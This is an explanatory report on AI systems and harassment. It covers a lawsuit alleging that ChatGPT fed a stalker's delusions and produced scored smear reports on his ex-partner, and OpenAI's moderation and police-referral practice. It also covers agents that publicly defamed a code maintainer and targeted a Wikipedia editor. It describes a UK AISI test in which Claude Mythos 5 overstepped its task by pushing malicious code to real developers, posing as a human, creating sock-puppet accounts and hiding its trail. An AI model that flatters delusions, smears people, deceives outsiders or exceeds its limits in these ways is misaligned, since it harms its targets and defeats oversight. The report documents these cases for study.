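The man was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, he became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough", told him that powerful forces were watching him and treated helicopters near his home as evidence. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He answered that he had never met anybody qualified to assess him, and that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

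He had also asked ChatGPT to analyse their break-up. It allegedly produced dozens of psychological reports on Doe, based only on what he told it. One accused her of gaslighting and described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Another gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and gave her 26%. Some of the reports had scoring tables, and at least one named a citation style that doesn't exist.

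He sent this material to Doe's family, friends, managers and business contacts, and to his own family. Doe also alleges that he faked her company email address, contacted her former employers and disclosed her private medical information.

A scored assessment is harder to discount than an angry email from a former boyfriend, because it looks as if somebody independent has examined the woman. The Stasi wanted roughly the same appearance of independence from the informer who visited elderly parishioners in Pankow. It isn't clear that any recipient believed the reports, but a client who receives one may keep his distance without saying why, and Doe would have to explain her private life to anyone who asked. She suffered panic attacks, changed her routines and twice considered taking her own life. Nothing in the complaint suggests that she came to doubt her own memory or judgement.

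Doe thought ChatGPT had mattered because it let him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and because the official look of that material strengthened his false beliefs. He still had to send the reports himself, but an AI agent with access to his email could have done that too.

### Chatbots that encourage a fixation

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable", and in August it admitted that the model had fallen short in recognising signs of delusion. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Doe's lawyers also cite a 2026 paper by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The paper claims that good reasoning alone doesn't protect a user, since the spiralling can affect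 even an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who weighs all evidence correctly.

Somebody with a grievance against a former partner is especially vulnerable to this, because the chatbot is given only one side of the story. A friend might know the former partner, ask what she said, or get tired of the subject. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged this man to blame everyone else for his disappointments, unlike a gaslighter, who gets the target to blame herself.

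His own emails complicate this account. He wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" but changed its assessment after thousands of hours of his input. Apparently it disagreed with him at first, and he persisted until it stopped. A chatbot shouldn't give in like that, but his persistence also suggests that he already held the belief and was looking for support. The complaint can't establish how ill he would have become without ChatGPT.

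Other cases are similar. In December 2025, a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig, a podcaster, on charges of stalking and threatening more than ten women. According to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and it encouraged him to continue the podcast because his "haters" were helping him build an audience. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing, then helped her plan his murder. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in California, the family of Suzanne Adams is suing over ChatGPT's alleged role in her killing by her son, and his estate is suing separately over his suicide.

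Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers by September 2026, about 30 of them new ones over a single school shooting. Court cases can't show how often chatbots encourage a fixation, because nobody sues when a chatbot discourages one.

### The account that OpenAI closed for a day

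On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told Doe's former boyfriend that it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, upheld its decision and would consider no further appeals. On 29 August it said that it had closed the account incorrectly, apologised and restored his access.

Doe's lawyers say that a human reviewer made this last decision even though the account contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows the titles from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the chats may not have existed in August. The second title may also be less sinister than it looks. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, guesses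 that it refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnea deprive their unborn babies of oxygen. The man's list of his files supports this guess, since it includes one about a claim of 400 million such asphyxiations a night.

OpenAI's original flag might have been a similar misunderstanding. A detector looking for weapons could react to talk of mass suffocation, and a reviewer could then correctly conclude that the man wasn't building a weapon. The court papers don't establish that this happened. If it did, OpenAI was right about the weapon but still restored the account of someone who was breaking its rules in another way. Those rules banned harassment, defamation, and scoring people by their social behaviour or personal traits.

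The man then emailed OpenAI to complain that his paid subscription hadn't come back, and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. He called the report "AI scientific research". On 31 August OpenAI replied, advising him to check that he had logged in to the right account. He answered that the matter was "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, too fast to read them.

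Whoever answered him was apparently handling a login problem and may never have opened the link. OpenAI had all the information it needed to see that he was targeting Doe, but the staff who closed accounts and those who fixed subscriptions may not have connected that information.

### One reply to the victim

Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November 2025. She gave the man's name and email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She described both a report that had scored her 31.2 out of 120 and the people he had sent it to. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered to provide documents.

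The next day, a reply from the customer support address called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was carefully reviewing the information. She says she never heard from the company again. OpenAI may have investigated without telling her, but the man's account stayed open and unrestricted until her lawyers contacted the company in April, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

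Doe's message to OpenAI, as quoted in the complaint, described humiliation and anxiety attacks but no threat of violence. The open threats came afterwards. On 31 December the man left a voicemail saying she didn't have much time to get out of this with her "legs intact". Later that day he allegedly used ChatGPT to convert a message into Base64, which makes text look like random characters, and sent it to Doe and her family with instructions for decoding it. The message said she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

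Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

### The order of 13 April

Doe sued the next day. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". It added that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

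The company also said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she got in November. OpenAI may have been referring to the man's imminent release, which was new.

Doe wanted more than a suspension because OpenAI had already reversed one. She asked the court to order OpenAI to keep the man off all its products and tell her if he tried to get back on. She also wanted the company to alert the police, warn anyone else he had threatened in his chats, and hand over the logs. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the logs by 17 April. Neither Bloomberg Government nor Volokh reports any order to warn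 other people.

Volokh objected to a court ordering OpenAI to cut the man off, though he didn't mind the company choosing to do so. The man wasn't a party to the case, so nobody at the hearing represented him, and as far as Volokh could learn, the judge didn't discuss the man's right to free speech. Volokh asks whether a court could order Google to close somebody's Gmail account because he had probably misused it for crimes. OpenAI's lawyers made a related argument, that a total ban would be too broad because a man might also use ChatGPT to look up ordinary information. They cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

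The order had little immediate effect on the man because it was short and OpenAI had already suspended his account. Volokh accepts that such an emergency order might be justified, especially if another court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously ill. But the criminal court had found this man unfit for trial and had not found him guilty. The order to hand over his logs may have harmed him more than the account lock did, because he lost control of thousands of hours of private conversation without a chance to object. Doe, however, had few other ways to find out if he was planning to hurt her.

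The court was due to decide on 6 May whether to issue a longer injunction. A search of news coverage up to early December found no report of what it decided.

### Darren Zhou

Zhou, a 25-year-old from Palm Beach County, Florida, spent about two months describing to ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend and himself. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that the messages named weapons Zhou claimed to have bought and described how he tracked her schedule and location. In May 2026 OpenAI made an emergency disclosure, which reached the county sheriff's office through the FBI.

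The woman had also been receiving harassing anonymous messages, which she kept. Detectives compared them with the chat records and found details that pointed only to Zhou. Either set of messages would have been less useful alone, because the chats might have been a fantasy he never acted on and the anonymous messages had no name attached.

On 13 August, less than three months after his arrest, Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. The judge withheld adjudication on all three counts, which in Florida means the court imposes a sentence without entering a formal conviction. Zhou received eight years of probation. The first part is strict, and he must wear a GPS ankle monitor for two years. He may not contact the woman or possess weapons. He must also complete a programme for abusive partners and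 a mental health evaluation, and take random drug and alcohol tests.

OpenAI's monitoring produced a good result here, though slowly. It isn't public when during those two months OpenAI first flagged the account, or when the messages became specific enough to report. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have told anyone about Zhou if he had used ChatGPT only to write the anonymous messages.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

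OpenAI set out its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) on 28 April 2026, less than three weeks after Doe sued. Automated systems scan what users write and do, and trained staff review whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user doesn't have to state the target, method and time for a case to qualify.

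An earlier failure probably influenced this wording. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after its automated system flagged it. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it hadn't told the police then because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The April text refers to risk instead of planning, which should cover more cases.

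Under a separate policy, OpenAI gives information to governments only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). The policy doesn't apply to people suing in civil court, so Doe needed a judge's order to get the logs.

Zhou's messages clearly fell under these rules because he had described a target, a method and steps he had already taken. The reports on Doe broke OpenAI's rules on harassment, so OpenAI could have banned their author. But they contained no threat to anyone's life, and Doe wouldn't have learned anything from a ban, because OpenAI normally deals only with the banned user. Its April text doesn't cover warning a target or what happens when a target writes in.

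A slow campaign of humiliation can therefore break a provider's rules for months without anyone outside the company hearing of it. In Doe's case, the humiliation came before threats that might have met the standard for a referral. But one case is too little to base a rule on, since many people who write cruelly about a former partner never threaten anyone.

Electronic harassment is a crime in California, and the court papers mention a separate warrant for the man's arrest on that charge. Police investigating such a crime can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce the chats, even if the company doesn't volunteer them. Doe's lawyers believe OpenAI gave prosecutors no help, but they don't say whether the prosecutors asked for any.

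OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't publish how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing those figures. Other providers also make referrals. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after she told Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

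### Privacy and false reports

Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reported that users were rattled to learn that staff could read flagged chats and pass some to the police. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, objects that OpenAI can disclose data in good faith without a court order and doesn't promise to tell the user. People who fear disclosure may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have urged them to get help.

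A Brazilian case partly supports the objection. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. Rijo writes that the man was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and that he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, investigators couldn't tell whether he had raised an idea himself or was responding to the chatbot.

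OpenAI says it restricts reviewers' access to user data and reserves deeper investigations for a limited subset of cases. It also considered privacy when deciding which users to refer. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier version of the rules, under which OpenAI did not automatically refer users who talked of harming themselves, only those who might be an imminent threat to others. The case of Zhou's former girlfriend is a strong argument for having some rule of this kind, because she knew that somebody was harassing her but may not have known that he was describing her murder to a chatbot.

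This defence works for emergencies. If the threshold were cruelty instead of danger to life, OpenAI's staff would have to read far more chats by people who are merely bitter about a divorce, and many of the extra referrals would be false positives.

Complaints from victims can help companies avoid part of this problem. Doe named the account's owner when she wrote to OpenAI, so the company could have looked in that one account for the report she described instead of searching millions of accounts for signs of humiliation. If the report was there, OpenAI could have banned the owner under its existing rules without telling the police.

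The weakness is that harassers can complain too, as the Chinese police operators said they had done against Hui Bo. Doe's former boyfriend had dozens of official-looking documents that described her as the abuser, and he could have attached them to a complaint. So a reviewer who knows what stalking looks like would have to check each complaint against the account itself, which takes time. If a user has already been flagged, the provider could at least send any complaint about him to the people who flagged him.

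### Suing the provider

To win on negligence, Doe must show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and that it harmed her by breaking that duty. Her lawyers argue that under California law people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from someone whose behaviour they can foresee. They also claim "negligent entrustment", the rule that can make a car owner liable for lending the car to a driver he knows is drunk. Other claims treat GPT-4o as a defective product.

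OpenAI has disputed such a duty in cases about mass shootings. It told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow in that litigation has argued that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defense either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

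On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. It argued that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). California's Supreme Court created that duty in 1976, in the *Tarasoff* case, after a patient told his therapist that he would kill a woman and then killed her. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times. This supports its claim that the chatbot behaved well but undercuts its claim that it had no reason to act, since each refusal was a sign of what the user wanted.

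Doe's case differs from these because she told OpenAI in writing that she was at risk, so the company can't easily argue that it didn't know. Her case also doesn't depend entirely on a duty to warn. She already knew that he was stalking her, and in November she mainly wanted OpenAI to close his account.

She may have more trouble proving that this would have protected her. The man made his worst threats by phone and text message, for which he didn't need ChatGPT, and he could have written more reports with another company's chatbot. He had also already sent many of them before she complained. But ChatGPT was the only adviser he trusted, so losing it might have slowed him down or led him to see a doctor, though it might also have made him angrier. The logs that Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to hand over should at least show how much of the campaign the man prepared with ChatGPT after 13 November.

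## The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who had turned down its code. Florence and Zhou chose the women they stalked, but probably nobody had told this agent to attack Shambaugh. The agent worked almost entirely in public on GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code, so anyone could follow most of what it did, but it is much harder to establish what its operator told it.

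### A rejected change to matplotlib

Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request", which a maintainer accepts or closes. By early 2026 coding agents were helping to produce so many poor proposals that volunteers struggled to review them, and matplotlib required that a human understand each change. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI rules of six open-source organisations and found that matplotlib's had the strongest language on enforcement. Matplotlib's rules barred bots and agents from dealing with the project directly, even to leave a comment.

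The agent was called MJ Rathbun, apparently after Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans. It ran on OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues tested. OpenClaw was very new. Peter Steinberger had released the first version as a weekend project in November 2025, and it got its final name on 29 January 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents.

The agent tried to make a small part of matplotlib faster. According to its blog post, Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), it first used a script to replace all 52 occurrences of one function with another, and the project's automatic checks failed almost immediately. The agent then reduced the change to three places and reported that the code took 36% less time to run.

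Shambaugh closed the request on 11 February, explaining that the task was for human contributors. He had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than fixing it would have taken, because he wanted to give new programmers something easy to learn on.

The agent went through Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that he had made similar changes himself. It also searched the internet for personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words, which Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog. In the post, the agent called him prejudiced and insecure, claimed he feared AI would make his work worthless, and presented invented details as facts. It linked to the post in a comment under the closed request, where the other maintainers would see it.

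A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists what the agent had done and what it had "learned", including that research about a person can be used as a weapon. The agent planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. The post is the closest thing in this case to a Stasi plan, though the agent published it. The agent's account isn't reliable. It claims to have gone from submitting the code to a public battle within two hours, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier post about the same request, dated the day before.

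Shambaugh answered in the thread, writing mostly for future agents that might read the page. The agent apologised there and in another post, but the attack stayed online. The agent also kept proposing code to other projects. Contributors to SymPy, a mathematics library, recognised the account and found that their new AI policy covered people who used AI but not agents acting alone. Manita proposed a rule against agents on 13 February, and SymPy still hadn't adopted it in early May.

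### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked his readers to help work out how the agent operated, and one showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The results, published on The Shamblog, show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The original request and the apology fall within the same period, so the request would date from 10 February at the earliest, although Manita and Amari date it to the 9th.

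No person works like that, so the record makes it very unlikely that somebody was simply pretending to be an agent. The record is weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, since an operator could have done so with one sentence in the seventh hour. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that somebody could have steered the agent for part of the time, but clearly not all of it.

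The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in an account The Shamblog quotes at length. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had told it to schedule its own reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and answering comments. They had also told it to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

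The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. By their account, when the agent reported comments on its code, they usually told it to reply without asking them. After the attack, it reported the bad reaction, and they replied, "you should act more professional". Since the agent was already reporting to the operator, a person could have checked its replies without any new technology.

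### The personality file

An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading a text file that describes its personality. The operator published what they said was Rathbun's file. It was written in plain English, and it described the agent as a brilliant programmer and told it to hold strong opinions, defend free speech, and not back down when it was right or let anyone intimidate it. It also told the agent not to be nasty or reveal private information, and allowed everything else.

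Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave often takes elaborate tricks to get past its training, but he found no sign of any here. Someone might write much the same file to stop an assistant from flattering them.

Nobody knows who wrote all of the agent's personality file. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to revise its own personality, and the operator couldn't say when the lines about free speech and not backing down appeared or changed. The agent may also have picked up some of its tone on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time. Shambaugh thinks parts of the file read like AI writing, but others contain spelling mistakes that look human.

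The personality file probably made the attack more likely, but it's hard to say how much from one incident, especially when the public record doesn't show which model wrote the post. A fair test would run the same model many times, with and without the combative lines, and reject its code each time. The instruction to blog about its dealings on GitHub may have mattered as much. An agent with that instruction was likely to write something about a rejection, and the personality file would then have mainly affected how hostile the post was.

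The rule against being nasty evidently wasn't enough. One of Shambaugh's readers, a programmer building a rival framework, argued that the agent had no safeguards beyond this file. That slightly overstates it, because commercial models are also trained to refuse some requests. But the setup didn't require anyone to approve a post about a named person before the agent published it.

### Shambaugh's odds and the case for a human hand

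Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or foresaw and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent was responsible. These are his personal judgements, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility.

As evidence that the agent acted autonomously, Shambaugh cites the speed of the research and the AI-sounding style of the posts, which differs greatly from the operator's misspelled prose. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which he thinks a troll would not have done. Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agent would have researched and written at the same speed and in the same style if the operator had ordered the attack in one line. A troll who already had worldwide attention would also have had little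 need for a second attack. Shambaugh also notes that the agent's blog carried a personality file matching the one the operator shared, but the operator could post to that blog, so the two copies aren't independent.

In a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Because the attack differed so much from the agent's earlier posts, one of Shambaugh's readers suspected that the operator was playing a character, took the rejection personally and retaliated in that role. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He also concedes that the operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and may have invented the whole story.

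His ordering still seems reasonable, because the operator's known instructions are enough to explain the attack without assuming a secret instruction. But the operator hasn't published the agent's full action log, which includes the operator's messages and could settle the question.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether someone ordered the attack, because a cheap tool for harassment and an agent that harasses people unasked are both bad. A reader objected that blurring the two gives malicious people an excuse. The reader has a point. A court would care about the operator's intent, and the distinction also matters to the target. Somebody who ordered one attack may well order another, and if nobody ordered it, the target could search for an enemy who doesn't exist.

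### Why this wasn't gaslighting

The agent had some of what a destabilization campaign needs. It knew enough about Shambaugh to write something personal, and it could post on its blog and comment where his colleagues would see it. But it had no access to his email or calendar, so it couldn't tamper with anything he relied on. It signed the posts with its usual name and called itself an AI, though its operator stayed anonymous.

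The agent didn't keep the attack up, either. Everything from the request to the apology took less than three days, by Shambaugh's reconstruction. The agent also made no effort to stop him or anyone else from checking its story, and it linked to the thread in which he had closed the request, where readers could find the reason.

The agent defamed Shambaugh and tried to shame him into accepting its code, but he had no reason to doubt his own memory. The same 1,100 words would have been more dangerous as a private complaint to his employer under a human programmer's name, because he would not have seen the complaint and could not have answered it.

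The maintainer was also unusually hard to unsettle. He had experimented with coding agents and knew he was dealing with one, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to write a long public response. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared.

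### A quarter of the comments, and some invented quotations

In his first post, Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual", but the next day he wrote that it had been effective. The attack failed to get the code into matplotlib, and the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine to be worth having. However, Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression of the comments he read, though it suggests that many people believed whichever account they read first.

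In the longer term, he worried about how other AI systems would use the post. One that screened job applicants might report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite, whereas a person might ask him about it first.

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included several quotations, supposedly from Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. His site blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible sentences instead. Ars Technica retracted the article two days later and admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had produced the quotations. The site then fired its senior AI reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) identifies the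 tools as ChatGPT and an experimental one based on Claude Code.

The invented quotations were harmless in themselves because they roughly matched Shambaugh's views. But in one respect they came closer to a destabilization campaign than the agent's attack did, because a source that people trust had attributed to him words he never said. Nobody meant the quotations to harm him. He could get them corrected because he noticed them and because Ars Technica had editors who were responsible for what it published. With the agent, he had nobody responsible to complain to until its operator came forward.

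### Several models and six more days

The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the same arrangement. One company might have received the code and another the blog posts. People often switch models to save money or compare them, so the operator may not have been trying to hide.

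A provider may still have been able to notice the attack. If a commercial model wrote the post, its provider handled a request to write 1,100 hostile words about a named man, but it may have lacked the context, such as the rejected code, the search for personal information and the comment that linked to the post. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if somebody asked for one on their websites. One of his readers replied that somebody who wanted a smear would instead ask for an emotional argument against discrimination, and that a model might well write that.

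A single company might not catch its own agents either. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes an attack on a public code library in May to OpenAI's internal agents.

The operator knew about the reaction but let Rathbun run for six days after the attack, and did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects the operator wanted to see how the experiment would turn out. The agent kept submitting code and blogging, under the same management and presumably with much the same personality file. It attacked nobody else, but that may have been luck. It stopped only after the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut it down. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

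### The agent that complained about Wikipedia's editors

A similar agent appeared on Wikipedia in March 2026 under the account name TomWikiAssist. It ran on OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how it wrote several articles, admitted to being an AI when volunteers questioned it, and lost its editing rights. About a week later, an editor asked what the agent's purpose had been. It answered at length and gave the full name of its supposed operator without being asked for it.

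When another editor tried to disable it with a text string meant to make Claude stop responding, the agent posted a complaint accusing that editor of harassment and of calling it a slur. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it. In one of its blog posts about the affair, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it complained that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have made its own choices.

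This was milder than the attack on Shambaugh, and the agent accepted in the blog that the block was fair. But it tried to get other people to act against its critic, which Rathbun had only listed as a possible next step. Wikipedia's editors would have judged such a complaint in public, whereas an employer may handle one about an employee privately.

Here too the agent may not have acted alone. The same string had silenced it the first time, and the editor it accused found evidence that the operator had changed its code before the second attempt. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the operator, a technology executive, said he had deployed the agent because Wikipedia was missing important material, and that he called the ban an "overreaction".

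Both agents announced what they were, so these cases may understate how severe such attacks can be. A woman commenting on Shambaugh's blog wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had deleted a social media page as a result. Her story is unconfirmed, but if true, it is much closer to a destabilization campaign than anything Rathbun did.

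### New limits at GitHub, and OpenClaw's growth

On 13 February, two days after the attack, GitHub let projects switch off pull requests or restrict them to approved collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and requests opened by an AI agent count towards the user's cap. Later that month it also let projects allow only collaborators to create "issues", the posts in which people report bugs (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026).

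GitHub's stated reason was the growing number of pull requests. Projects accepted about 25 million a month in January 2023, and that figure had since risen to more than 90 million, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). One developer called the February settings hostile to open source and wanted GitHub to detect agents and let projects block them instead. Shambaugh's case supports part of that complaint. If matplotlib had accepted requests only from collaborators, Rathbun would have had no rejected request to write angrily about, but the beginners for whom Shambaugh had set the task aside couldn't have submitted their work either.

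None of these settings stops an agent from attacking somebody on its own website, which GitHub also hosted in this case. GitHub's terms are more relevant. A clause recorded in May by ConductAtlas (2026) allows only humans to create accounts, and GitHub counts anyone who directs an account's use as its user. By that wording, Rathbun's operator was the user. But the rule doesn't help a target much if GitHub can't identify the operator.

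Manita and Amari found no AI regulation or project policy that addresses an agent publishing attacks on a named person after a rejection. The European Union's AI Act protects people from systems that exploit their vulnerabilities, but Manita and Amari read it as covering only users, and Shambaugh never used Rathbun. Defamation law still applies to people, if the target can identify someone to sue.

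OpenClaw kept growing, and by late April it had more than 1,800 contributors. Steinberger joined OpenAI on 15 February, with a plan for a foundation to govern the project. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* advises people to treat such an agent like a new employee, with minimal permissions, clear rules and close supervision. Much of the concern is about agents leaking their owners' files and passwords. Rathbun's operator guarded against this by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, but that did not protect Shambaugh's reputation.

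## Tests of whether models will harass or manipulate a person

Only the operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun knows what instructions it had when it attacked Scott Shambaugh. In a controlled test, researchers write the instructions, keep the whole log and can rerun the same situation with one thing changed. They normally use invented victims, but the most informative test so far accidentally involved real people.

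### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well new models can break into computer systems. In July 2026 it challenged seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a practice network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 of the 122 runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI left the internet on so that the models could download tools. To see the most the models could do, it switched off the model companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse for hacking.

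In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly told Mythos 5 that the intended route to the flag was off limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that after the agent's permitted attempts failed, it noticed that a machine in the practice network contacted GitHub. It searched GitHub for a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from, found one belonging to developers with no link to the test, and submitted malicious code to them.

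The agent also emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). An outside developer ran some of the agent's other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then created another account and used it to endorse the change on GitHub and send another email vouching for it. According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code, but the agent was still pressing for it when it reached its token limit and the run ended.

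AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Anthropic said it had not seen a model try to manipulate real people like this in any earlier incident or internal test.

The extra account is the tactic most like a destabilization campaign. Someone who doubts a stranger's claim looks for a second opinion, and the agent wrote that opinion itself. It failed because a real third person had already looked at the code. A woman who gets a worrying message about her husband may not know anyone who has already checked the claim, and she can't test it the way a developer can run code in an isolated environment.

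However, Mythos 5 was trying to get the flag, not to hurt the maintainer. If he had accepted the code, further messages to him would have served no purpose. A campaign against a person needs an agent that continues after each success, and this incident provides no evidence on whether a model would do that.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This is some evidence that a false identity can outlast the agent that made it, even if no operator arranges this.

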